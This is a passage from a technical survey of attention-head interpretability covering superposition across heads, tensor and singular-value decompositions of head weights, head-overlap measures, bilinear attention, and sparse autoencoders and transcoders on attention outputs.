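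### Five attentional features in two heads

The skip-trigram models did not establish what the true units were. In January 2024 Anthropic tried a model whose units were known by construction. The researchers generated fixed, random and highly sparse OV weights $W_1,\dots,W_5$ for five attentional features. For every training sample they drew a residual stream of random numbers and five random, highly sparse attention patterns $P_1,\dots,P_5$. They computed the target output by applying all five features and then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

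The trained model had only two heads. It received the five patterns and learned a mixing matrix with two rows and five columns, which it used to combine both the patterns and the OV weights:

$$A^h=\sum_f m_{hf}P_f,\qquad W^h=\sum_g m_{hg}W_g .$$

If $m_f$ is the column that lists how much feature $f$ draws on each head, the output before the ReLU is

$$\sum_h A^h\otimes W^h=\sum_{f,g}(m_f\cdot m_g)\;P_f\otimes W_g .$$

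A perfect copy would need $m_f\cdot m_g$ to be one when $f=g$ and zero otherwise, which is impossible for five vectors in a plane because they cannot all be perpendicular. Any other arrangement lets the pattern of one feature trigger the OV circuit of another. Anthropic trained the model to minimise the squared error and plotted the five columns as points. The geometry was "strongly reminiscent" of *Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 work on storing features in too few dimensions, in which five sparse features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon.

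We can calculate why a pentagon would be a good arrangement here. Let feature $g$ copy coordinate $g$ into itself, and suppose a position attends to one token, $(1,1,1,1,1)$, through feature 1 alone. The target is $(1,0,0,0,0)$. If the columns are unit vectors 72 degrees apart, the layer produces

$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31),$$

and the ReLU removes the two negative errors. Shortening the columns so that $m_f\cdot m_f=0.84$ gives the best compromise, $(0.84,\ 0.26,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.26)$, with a squared error of 0.16. The table compares this with other arrangements, using the best column lengths in each case and averaging over which feature is active:

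| Arrangement of the five columns | Error with ReLU | Error without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per head, three features dropped | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two opposite pairs, one feature dropped | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Regular pentagon | 0.16 | 0.60 |

Without the ReLU, sharing heads does not help, because no arrangement of two heads does better than 0.60. With the ReLU, sharing helps as long as the errors land on coordinates that should be zero. This may explain why Anthropic rarely saw signs of superposition when the OV circuits were dense. Dense circuits write to the same coordinates, so the ReLU cannot remove an error without affecting the wanted output. Sparse patterns also help, because the errors of two features add up when both are active at the same position.

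This model is also a favourable case for tensor decomposition. The two mixed OV circuits are the slices of the tensor $\sum_g W_g\circ m_g$, and the columns $m_g$ are the features' head loading vectors. In the pentagon example the k-ranks are 5, 5 and 2, which add up to 12, the minimum that Kruskal's theorem requires for five terms. The ratio $W^2(W^1)^{-1}$ has the eigenvalues 0, 3.08, −0.73, 0.73 and −3.08, one for each feature, so the two heads' OV circuits are enough to recover all five features. The earlier result that minimal decompositions contain only single-head terms doesn't apply here, because it assumed that heads read and write independent directions, whereas these two heads read and write the same five directions.

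He, Wang and colleagues cite the five-feature model as a direct demonstration of attention superposition. It shows the geometry but leaves out much of what a real head does. The model receives the attention patterns as inputs, so it has no QK circuit to learn. A pentagon also requires some negative entries in the mixing matrix, which can produce negative attention weights that a softmax head cannot have. Finally, the model has to build its OV circuits from the five true ones with the same matrix that mixes the patterns, whereas a transformer's learned weights need not have this form.

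### Two regression tasks in three heads

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies a model with real softmax heads that learn their own attention patterns. Each prompt contains 40 examples of an input $x$ and a response $y$, followed by a new input $x_q$ whose response the model must predict. The response is a weighted sum of the input's features plus noise, and the weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

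A trained head compares the query $x_q$ with each example and averages the examples' responses, using the comparisons to set the weights. When all features matter equally, two numbers describe the head; $\omega$ sets how attention depends on similarity, and $\mu$ multiplies the average. Models with two heads learned a positive head, which gives more weight to similar inputs and adds their responses, and a negative head, which gives more weight to dissimilar inputs and subtracts theirs. Since $\omega$ is small, $e^{\omega s}\approx1+\omega s$, where $s$ is the similarity. The constant terms from the two heads cancel, leaving approximately one step of gradient descent on the regression problem.

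The researchers then gave the model two tasks at once. There were six features: features 1–4 determined the response in task 1, and features 3–6 determined it in task 2. A single head used one set of attention weights for both tasks and emphasised the shared features, with $\omega$ about 0.5 for features 3 and 4 and 0.42 for the rest. Two heads formed one positive-negative pair that also served both tasks. Four heads split into two pairs, one per task, and each pair ignored the features irrelevant to its task.

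With three heads there is no room for two separate pairs, yet the model learned approximately the same predictor as with four. All three heads contributed to both tasks. One was positive, one was negative, and the remaining head was negative for task 1 and positive for task 2. We can construct a solution with this pattern:

| | $\omega$, features 1–2 | $\omega$, features 3–4 | $\omega$, features 5–6 | $\mu$, task 1 | $\mu$, task 2 |
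|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.33 | −6.67 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Head 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −3.33 | 3.33 |

Multiplying each head's $\omega$ by its $\mu$ and adding the results gives how strongly a task uses a group of features. For task 1 and features 1–2, the sum is $0+0.67+0.33=1$. For features 5–6, which task 1 should ignore, it is $0.33+0-0.33=0$. The other combinations also give the intended values, and each task's $\mu$ values sum to zero, so the constant parts cancel.

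In this approximation, the layer has enough heads for both tasks, because three heads whose $\mu$ values add up to zero still provide two independent combinations of patterns. By the same count, $N+1$ heads would be enough for $N$ tasks. Interference between the tasks appears in the next term of the exponential's expansion, which depends on $\omega^2$. These terms cancel exactly in a positive-negative pair. In the three-head solution, the sum of $\mu\omega^2$ for task 1 and features 5–6 is −0.067, so features that belong only to task 2 slightly disturb task 1.

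He, Pan and colleagues expect superposition whenever the number of heads is more than two but less than twice the number of tasks. They tested this only with three heads and two tasks, and the learned pattern varied between runs.

Evidence from another trained model is weaker. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in a small transformer, the second-layer heads' attention to the correct token levelled off at a weight of about 0.8 rather than reaching 1. The paper proposes superposition as an explanation, based on how the heads interact, and calls the evidence preliminary.

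### Computations that one head cannot do

Heads may also share a computation because no single head can perform it. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, researchers could barely read a number's parity (whether it is odd or even) from any single head, but could read it almost perfectly from the heads' combined output. This led Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) to ask how many heads a yes-or-no function of $n$ bits requires, in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the paper's theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

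The setting is a single attention layer that reads the bits from a fixed query token, followed by a linear threshold. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 multiplies its unnormalised attention weight by some constant $\alpha$. Since a bit is only ever 0 or 1, we can write $\alpha^{x_i}=1+(\alpha-1)x_i$, which is linear in $x_i$. The softmax numerator and denominator are therefore both linear in the bits, and a layer with $H$ heads computes

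$$S(x)=c+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{a_h\cdot x+b_h}{c_h\cdot x+d_h}.$$

The denominators are positive, so multiplying $S$ by all of them preserves its sign and leaves a polynomial of degree at most $H$. A single head can therefore compute only linear threshold functions of the bits. For parity, the sign must flip each time the number of ones increases by one, so it flips $n$ times between no ones and $n$ ones. This requires a polynomial of degree $n$ and hence at least $n$ heads. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that $n$ heads are also enough. For any function that depends only on the number of ones, the required number of heads equals the number of flips. For example, "at least half are ones" requires one head, and "exactly three of ten are ones" requires two.

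The polynomial's degree doesn't always give the number of heads needed. A polynomial of degree two can match the sign of one ten-bit function, but the function still requires at least three heads.

The number of heads needed also depends on the readout applied to the layer's output. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* allows a polynomial of degree $D$ in place of the linear threshold, and proves that $n$-bit parity then requires $D\times H\ge n$. Twelve-bit parity takes 12 heads with a linear readout, but three with a polynomial of degree four. So a computation that appears distributed when measured with a linear probe might need fewer heads in a network whose later layers are nonlinear.

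The same work shows that combining two simple tasks in one head can require a much larger dimension or higher numerical precision. One head with a linear readout can find either the smallest or the largest number in a list. To find both among $n$ numbers drawn from about $n^2$ or more possible values, a single head's dimension or numerical precision must grow roughly as $\sqrt n$, while logarithmic growth in dimension is enough for two heads.

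In the parity case, many heads carry one computation, which is the reverse of superposition. A penalty like the one in gated attention blocks would work against this arrangement, because all the heads need to attend to the same bits.

### Effective subspace attention

If only the sum of the heads' contributions matters, we can try to measure it directly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* does this for transformers trained on sequences from several independent hidden factors. The approach requires knowing what the layer should compute. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) had shown how to predict this for certain hidden Markov models, processes in which an unobserved state changes at random and emits tokens. It derived a trained transformer's attention patterns and OV vectors by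 adapting the equations for optimal prediction to the limits of attention.

Effective subspace attention is a number that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits move, to recover the whole layer's contribution within one factor's subspace. When the subspace is a single direction with unit vector $u$, a natural version is

$$E_{ij}=\sum_h A^h_{ij}\;u^\top W^h_{OV}\,u .$$

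Suppose a factor requires the current token to count with weight 1, the one before it with −0.5, then 0.25 and −0.125. No single head can do this, because its attention weights are all positive and its OV circuit multiplies them by the same number. Two heads can:

| Distance from the current token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, multiplied by 1.25 along $u$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
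| Head 2, multiplied by −0.625 along $u$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Combined weight $E$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

A softmax can only approximate the zeros. Neither pattern resembles the required weights, but their combination matches them. Splitting head 2's work between two heads would change the individual patterns but not the bottom row.

How the trained models divided the factors among their heads depended on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process (the eigenvalues that govern how the influence of past tokens fades). Effective subspace attention makes a hard-to-interpret set of heads interpretable, but it requires knowing the factor's subspace first. It also doesn't identify a unique division of the factors among heads, because it is designed to give the same result for every division with the same total.

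### Which cases are superposition in the strict sense

Whether a model has more attentional features than heads, as strict superposition requires, often depends on what we count as one feature:

| Model | Features and heads | Interference | Strict superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built rules | 3 in 2 | yes | yes, but nobody trained the weights |
| Skip-trigrams with the cancelling algorithm | many rules, or 2 jobs, in 2 | almost none | no, if we count jobs |
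| January 2024 mixing model | 5 in 2 | yes | yes, but the heads are not softmax heads |
| Regression | 2 tasks, or 4 positive and negative roles, in 3 | small | only if we count roles |
| Parity of $n$ bits | 1 in $n$ | none | no |
| Factored sequences | varies | depends on the division | sharing alone does not establish it |

The regression model comes closest to a trained softmax layer with strict superposition. Counting four roles is reasonable because the four-head model gives each role its own head. But the three-head model computes nearly the same function with two combinations of patterns, and describing it by those combinations takes only two units, fewer than its three heads.

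## Factoring head weights into shared parts

Unlike with a toy model, we don't have a list of the true computations in a trained language model, but we can search its weights for directions that several heads use. The methods in this section mostly rely on standard linear and multilinear algebra. Each needs some constraint to produce a definite answer, so we have to ask whether the model itself satisfies that constraint.

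### Shared query and key directions

In *Multi-Head Attention*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) suspected that different heads often detect the same properties, such as whether a token is a verb. They examined BERT-base, which has 12 heads of dimension 64 in each layer. Individual heads used most of their 64 dimensions. But when they summed the QK circuits of a layer, a third of the 768 dimensions captured almost all of the variance. The sum would have full rank if the query directions were linearly independent and the key directions were too. However, variance depends on squared singular values, so directions with small weights barely affect this measure.

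They proposed collaborative attention, in which all heads choose from $R$ shared pairs of directions:

$$W^h_{QK}\approx\sum_{r=1}^{R}m_r(h)\,q_r k_r^\top .$$

Each pair contributes to the score when the current token matches $q_r$ and the attended token matches $k_r$. The weight $m_r(h)$, an entry in the mixing matrix, sets how strongly that match affects head $h$'s score. This factorization is a CP decomposition of the tensor that stacks the QK circuits, and the vectors $m_r$ are the attention-score counterpart of head loading vectors. Each head keeps its own value and output matrices. In practice, all heads use one key matrix, and each head rescales the shared query directions with its own weights (*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, 2026).

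Ordinary attention is the special case with 768 pairs, each used by a single head. As with the OV circuits, if the stacked query matrices and the stacked key matrices are both invertible, every exact decomposition with 768 terms has only single-head terms. To find shared pairs in such a layer, we have to use more terms or accept some approximation error.

Cordonnier and colleagues accepted an error. They also trained models with shared directions from scratch:

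| Model | Query/key dimensions per layer | Ordinary heads, full size | Ordinary heads, reduced size | Shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, trained from scratch (BLEU score) | 512 → 64 | 27.40 | 26.77 | 27.31 |
| Small image classifier, trained from scratch (accuracy) | 768 → 192 | 68.1% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| DeiT-B image classifier, converted after training (accuracy) | 768 → 256 | 81.7% | – | 80.7% |
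| BERT-base, converted after training (average on the GLUE language tasks) | 768 → 256 | 83.0 | – | 81.7 |

Sharing clearly outperforms making every head narrower, but this may be because it gives each head a higher rank, not because several heads need the same properties. A head in the shared translation model can use all 64 directions, while each of the eight narrow heads has only eight.

The converted models are better evidence about ordinary heads, but the BERT result depends on retraining after the conversion. Without retraining, performance dropped with fewer than about 512 dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the average fell to 77.6 even after retraining. ALBERT, which uses the same layer weights at every depth, lost about two points at 512 dimensions. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that its heads overlap less because one layer has to perform the functions of many layers.

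Limiting the factorization to a small number of shared pairs can make it unique without requiring perpendicular directions. A compressed layer with 256 terms can easily meet Kruskal's condition, which guarantees that this compressed layer has only one set of directions. But another compressed layer with different directions might fit the original almost as well, and Cordonnier and colleagues do not discuss uniqueness. Their results give some reason to expect overlap between heads, but little reason to treat each $q_r$ and $k_r$ as a feature.

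### A shared Tucker decomposition

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TensorLLM*, compress all four weight matrices of a layer together. For each head they stack the query, key, value and transposed output matrices into a tensor $\mathcal W^h$ of size $d\times d_{\text{head}}\times4$. They then fit a Tucker decomposition in which all heads share the factor matrices and each head has its own core $G^h$:

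$$\mathcal W^h_{abt}\approx\sum_{p=1}^{R_1}\sum_{q=1}^{R_2}\sum_{s=1}^{R_3}G^h_{pqs}\,U^{(1)}_{ap}\,U^{(2)}_{bq}\,U^{(3)}_{ts}.$$

Here $a$ is a residual-stream coordinate, $b$ is a coordinate inside the head, and $t$ selects one of the four matrices. The ranks $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ determine how much the weights are compressed. Gu and colleagues interpret the shared factors as a space common to all heads and the cores as each head's specialisation.

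Compressing the attention weights of one layer at a time in RoBERTa, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, without retraining, raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On questions drawn from Wikidata, for example, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 68.8% with one layer's attention weights compressed 47-fold. The largest compression, 247-fold, raised GPT-J's accuracy on HotpotQA from 19.6% to 20.15%, but its loss also rose, from 3.40 to 4.49.

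Finding a layer's true parts is unlikely to explain such extreme compression. GPT-J has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and about 67 million attention weights per layer. A 247-fold reduction leaves about 271,000 numbers, so $U^{(1)}$ can have at most 66 columns. All the heads in the layer then have to read and write within the same 66 dimensions. If accuracy holds up under this restriction, the layer may matter little for the test. The best settings also differed between datasets, but a layer's true parts should not depend on which dataset is used to test it.

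The accuracy gains also do not require structure shared between heads. LASER, an earlier method, improved models by truncating the singular value decomposition of individual weight matrices. Gu and colleagues found that compressing all four types of matrix together worked better than compressing only one type. They did not compare this with compressing all four separately, which would have isolated the benefit of decomposing them jointly.

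A more basic problem with interpreting the factors is that they can depend on the basis used inside each head. By the equivalence theorem, we can change this basis without changing the model. The tenth query coordinate of one head therefore has no special relation to the tenth query coordinate of another, or to the tenth value coordinate of the same head, but TensorLLM lines these coordinates up along its second index. Rotating one head's queries and keys would leave every output the same but could change the decomposition. Klein and colleagues avoid this dependence by stacking the QK and OV circuits instead.

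Like any Tucker decomposition, this one determines at most the spaces that its factors span, and there is no reason to think that the model's features follow the perpendicular axes chosen within those spaces. Successful compression shows that the model can keep the tested behaviour without much of the detail in its weights, but compressing with many different sets of directions would show the same thing.

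### Singular vectors inside a head

The singular value decomposition of a QK circuit does not depend on the basis inside the head. It writes the attention score, before division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, as a sum of at most $d_{\text{head}}$ terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

If the nonzero $\sigma_k$ all differ, the factorization is unique because the $u_k$ must be perpendicular to each other, as must the $v_k$. This holds for any matrix.

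Training can make features satisfy this constraint. The toy model in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* learns a direction for each feature while an attention head learns which pairs of features to match. The loss rewards both reconstructing all the features and producing the correct attention pattern. With 20 features in ten dimensions and one pair for the head to match, the top singular vectors aligned with that pair. The two features also became perpendicular to the other 18, which reduced interference. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head matched 20 pairs, and all 40 features aligned with singular vectors.

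The researchers also proved a result for a single pair, with feature $x$ in the current token and feature $y$ in the attended token. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the features that can occur in the two tokens, the trained head has the singular vectors

$$u\propto(XX^\top)^{-1}x,\qquad v\propto(YY^\top)^{-1}y .$$

When the features spread evenly over all directions, both inverses are multiples of the identity, so the singular vectors align exactly with the features. Otherwise the singular vectors tilt away. To measure how far, the researchers trained heads on features about as unevenly spread as they estimated GPT-2's to be. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

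If two perpendicular pairs were equally important, the decomposition could mix them even though the features met the orthogonality constraint. In the larger model, the target scores fell steadily from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last, which helps prevent mixing by keeping the singular values distinct.

Features that aren't perpendicular cause mixing too. Suppose a head matches two pairs, the first twice as strongly as the second:

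$$W_{QK}=2\,p_1k_1^\top+p_2k_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

with $p_1=(1,0)$, $p_2=(0.6,0.8)$, $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0,1)$. Only the query directions overlap, but the singular vectors on the key side are also wrong. They are about $(0.94,0.33)$ and $(-0.33,0.94)$, 19 degrees away from $k_1$ and $k_2$. If the current token is $p_2$ and the attended token is $k_2$, the whole score of 1 comes from the second pair. The singular value decomposition splits it into 0.48 and 0.52, as if two features had matched.

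A cross-head decomposition could avoid this mistake because it doesn't require perpendicular vectors, as decomposing each head separately does. If another head matched the same pairs with strengths 1 and 2, the two QK circuits would determine both pairs exactly, by the eigenvector argument given earlier.

### Testing alignment in language models

We can't compare singular vectors with a language model's features directly, because we don't know the features. But if the two align, a few terms should account for most of the attention to a token. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* tests this prediction, called sparse attention decomposition. Since softmax depends only on differences between scores, the researchers took the score of the attended token, subtracted the average score of the other tokens, and decomposed the result into singular-vector terms $t_1,\dots,t_n$.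 They measured how evenly the terms contribute with

$$S=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_k|t_k|\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k t_k^2},$$

which is 1 if all terms have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero.

The researchers used heads known to take part in indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "Anna and Tom were late, so Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". In Pythia-160M, $S$ fell as training progressed. The fall disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so it depends on the vectors' particular directions. The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, so the result also can't be explained by a few large singular values dominating every score.

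Typically, one to four terms were enough to reach the full score difference in Pythia. This count is less informative than $S$ because terms can cancel. For example, if the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −4, the first alone exceeds their total of 1, though all four matter. Some heads also did not become very sparse. The evidence therefore supports alignment in some heads on one task, but it does not show that each singular vector is a feature. The researchers note that some singular vectors might instead follow directions common to many features.

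In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested whether a few singular directions are enough to reproduce GPT-2 small's behaviour. They decomposed the attention circuits and MLP matrices, including biases, and learned a number between 0 and 1 for each direction that set how much of it to keep. They trained these numbers to keep predictions close to the original model's while using few directions. For indirect object identification, they kept about 9% of the directions. Accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and 77% of the top predictions matched the original model's. On a task about comparing numbers, only 33% matched.

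Ahmad and colleagues also examined head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), one of the heads that copy the correct name. One singular direction separated names from action words such as "went", another responded strongly to names, and a third marked the start of the text. This suggests that one head can perform several functions, but they acknowledge that they have no formal reason to equate singular directions with functions. They treated each matrix separately, so their method cannot identify a computation that several heads share.

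The axes can come from data instead. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a property and compare keys that match the query on that property with keys that don't, keeping the other properties fixed. If $q$ is the query and $k_+$ and $k_-$ are the matching and non-matching keys, they decompose

$$\Delta C=\mathbb E[q\,k_+^\top]-\mathbb E[q\,k_-^\top].$$

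The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ span the query and key directions for that property. Vectors for the same property are perpendicular, but the subspaces for different properties can overlap. In toy heads with two hidden variables, the method found the right number of dimensions for each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When Lee and colleagues swapped two keys' coordinates in both subspaces, all the attention moved from one token to the other.

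They then used the method to find subspaces for semantic categories in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. The answer is definite here because a person chose the property, not because of orthogonality alone. The model may use smaller units, as in the toy heads, where a variable with several independent coordinates split into separate parts.

### How much do heads overlap?

We can also measure sharing without choosing individual directions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the subspaces that heads read from and write to. The projection kernel is

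$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{head}}}\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later angle is the smallest that remains among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. In GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones.

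This measure compares subspaces, so it doesn't depend on the basis inside a head, whereas a comparison of raw weights or individual query coordinates does. Cordonnier and colleagues argued that a rotation could make the query subspaces of two otherwise identical heads perpendicular, but a rotation inside a head leaves its subspace unchanged.

For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation gives an average kernel of $64^2/768\approx5.3$ with a standard deviation of 0.11. The values they measured differed clearly from this distribution when they compared queries with queries, keys with keys, values with values, or outputs with outputs. Pairs of heads with the same known role in indirect object identification also tended to overlap more than other pairs.

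This supports the idea that heads share directions, but the kernel does not identify them. A value of 5.3 could mean that about five directions coincide, or that all 64 principal angles are around 73 degrees. Only the first case could pass the earlier test for cross-head units in a minimal decomposition of the OV circuits, because that test requires two heads to read exactly the same direction, which means a principal angle of zero.

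### Models that are exact tensors

Softmax prevents us from writing a whole attention layer as one finite tensor of weights. Bilinear attention replaces it with the product of two linear scores:

$$y_i=\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}(x_i^\top B^h x_j)(x_i^\top C^h x_j)\,W^h_{OV}\,x_j .$$

$B^h$ and $C^h$ are separate QK circuits. Each term contains $x_i$ twice and $x_j$ three times, so the layer is a polynomial of degree five. All its coefficients fit in a single tensor with one output index and five input indices.

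In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (2026), Logan Riggs trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found that the tensor variant needed about 4% more batches to reach the same loss. After allowing for differences in speed and size, Riggs estimated that bilinear attention was between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. Smaller bilinear models did much worse than their softmax counterparts, which Riggs attributed to settings tuned for softmax. The trained models also normalised queries and keys, which is not a tensor network operation, so they were not exact tensors throughout.

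An exact tensor doesn't automatically have meaningful parts. If all three circuits have rank one, a head contributes

$$o\,(q\cdot x_i)(q'\cdot x_i)(k\cdot x_j)(k'\cdot x_j)(v\cdot x_j),$$

and exchanging $k$, $k'$ and $v$ leaves the result unchanged, much like the swap in linear attention. A model that is easier to analyse as a tensor can therefore be less definite about its attentional features.

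Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, remove such irrelevant differences by averaging the tensor over all orders of its input indices. For example, we can store the function $x_1x_2$ in either of two matrices,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{or}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two matrices have a cosine similarity of zero, although they compute the same function. Averaging each with its transpose gives the same matrix, so their similarity becomes one.

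Tensor similarity generalises this to whole networks:

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathcal A,\mathcal B)=\frac{\langle\mathcal A,M\mathcal B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle\mathcal A,M\mathcal A\rangle\,\langle\mathcal B,M\mathcal B\rangle}} .$$

The matrix $M$ performs the averaging and can also weight different parts of the tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose $M$ so that $\langle\mathcal A,M\mathcal B\rangle$ equals the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian random inputs. The similarity is one exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. A recursive algorithm computes the similarity layer by layer without building the full tensor, which would be very large.

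Researchers compared 101 checkpoints of a two-layer bilinear attention model trained on text. Tensor similarity revealed several periods of training, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Tensor similarity did not show what had changed between periods, and its use of Gaussian inputs gives weight to differences that might never matter on real text.

We can use tensor similarity to check that a proposed decomposition adds up to the original function. But all exact decompositions have a similarity of one, so we still need a constraint on the parts to choose between them.

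One of the authors has suggested that block terms are a better match for features than CP or Tucker terms. The proposed blocks pair one output direction $o_r$ with a low-rank matrix $E_r$ of input interactions. For a bilinear layer that multiplies two linear readings of the same vector $x$, this means

$$y=\sum_r o_r\,(x^\top E_r x).$$

The reasoning is that components which write to the same direction belong together, however complicated the inputs that activate them. For example, CP decomposition can split a unit that writes $o\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ into $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, or equally well into $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$. The block keeps $E=I$ whole, so the arbitrary choice between these splits stays inside the block.

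The vector in these blocks is an output direction, so a block can combine contributions from several heads. In the blocks used earlier to recover heads, the vector was an attention pattern.

De Lathauwer's condition would make the blocks unique, but it requires all their input directions to be independent. Weaker conditions allow the input directions to overlap, but the simplest generic bound still limits the number of blocks to the number of output dimensions. There is no clear reason to expect features in superposition to stay within these limits. The grouping rule can also fail, because a model may write two unrelated results along the same direction and distinguish them using the rest of the residual stream.

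The same author reported struggling to find any decomposition with a clear meaning. A related method puts multilayer tensor networks into a standard form so that more singular vectors can be removed. However, this leaves nearly every remaining part of one layer connected to nearly every part of the next. Rotating the parts can remove some of these connections, but the method still relies on singular value decomposition, and keeping the parts perpendicular limits how sparse the connections can become.

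## Learned replacement layers whose units can span heads

An attention layer's weights allow many decompositions into units that span heads. Sparse dictionary learning selects one based on the layer's behaviour on real text. Researchers record the layer's activations on many tokens and train a set of units, called a dictionary, to reproduce them with only a few active on each token. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more units than the activations have dimensions. Researchers judge the result by its reconstruction error and its L0, the average number of active units per token.

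### Autoencoders on attention outputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes a vector $z$ as a list of non-negative activations $f_r$ and rebuilds $z$ from them:

$$f_r=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r\cdot z+b_r),\qquad \hat z=b+\sum_r f_r\,d_r,\qquad \text{loss}=\|z-\hat z\|^2+\lambda\sum_r f_r .$$

The penalty on the sum of the activations, called an L1 penalty, keeps most of them at zero.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the heads' weighted averages of values, before the output matrix. They joined the averages from all heads into a single vector $z$ so that one unit could draw on several heads. Each unit's direction $d_r$ then consists of one slice per head, and the length of a slice, divided by the total length of all slices, estimates that head's share. With frozen patterns, we can also trace a unit's activation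 back to individual tokens. If $w_{r,h}$ is the slice of $w_r$ for head $h$, then

$$w_r\cdot z_i=\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\big(w_{r,h}^\top W^h_V\big)\,x_j .$$

A unit can therefore read a different direction through each head, which a single CP term cannot do.

In GPT-2 small, the average number of units active per token ranged from 3 to 21 across the 12 layers. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the reconstruction, the model kept 76–99% of the improvement in loss that the layer normally provides. They inspected 30 units per layer and judged 60–97% of them interpretable. One unit in a two-layer model was active on the second X in texts of the form "X board … X", where "board" is likely to come next. In a million tokens, the unit was inactive in 68 such cases, and "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in all of them.

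The slices show which heads a unit draws on, but their lengths depend on the basis inside each head. If we double one head's value matrix and halve its output matrix, the model computes the same function, but that head's part of $z$ doubles. A unit that drew equally on two heads would then seem to take 67% of its activity from one of them. The reconstruction error also changes, because the loss measures errors in $z$, including those that the output matrix barely passes on.

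A unit can also span heads without reflecting a joint computation. Two heads that attend to the same token both carry information about it, so their results vary together, and one unit can describe both instead of two. Jermyn and colleagues found a similar reduction across layers when they trained an SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active units as two separate SAEs. They considered this significant evidence for attention representations that span layers, but both layers compute their values from the same residual stream. A property of a token can therefore appear in both, and the joint SAE then represents it with one active unit instead of two.

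*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* explains the dead units in attention SAEs by the low effective rank of attention outputs. Effective rank measures how evenly activations spread over the available dimensions. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after dividing them by their sum. For attention outputs it is about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A unit that starts in a random direction therefore points partly outside the space that the data mostly occupy. Starting the units inside that space and modifying the optimiser reduced the share of dead units from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million units on Llama-3.1-8B.

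In the same measurements, the weakest output directions come mainly from the output matrix, so the layer's inputs are not the only cause of the low effective rank. This makes it more plausible that a short approximate decomposition of the weights could include cross-head units, as in the earlier example with two nearly redundant heads.

An attention SAE describes what the layer writes at a position, but not why the heads attended where they did. Its units also have no fixed rule for moving information, because the heads' contributions to a unit vary from prompt to prompt.

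### Multi-token transcoders

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. In the multi-token transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues, each unit reads the residual stream at every position, and the original model's attention patterns carry its activation to later positions. Leaving out the output bias, unit $r$ computes

$$f_r(j)=\mathrm{ReLU}(v_r\cdot x_j+b_r),\qquad g_r(i)=c_r(0)\,f_r(i)+\sum_j\sum_h c_r(h)\,A^h_{ij}\,f_r(j),$$

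and the prediction is $\hat y_i=\sum_r g_r(i)\,u_r$. The head loading vector $c_r$ can spread the unit over any number of heads. The extra weight $c_r(0)$ lets a unit act at its own position without moving information, as an MLP neuron does. Each unit moves a single number and writes it along a single direction.

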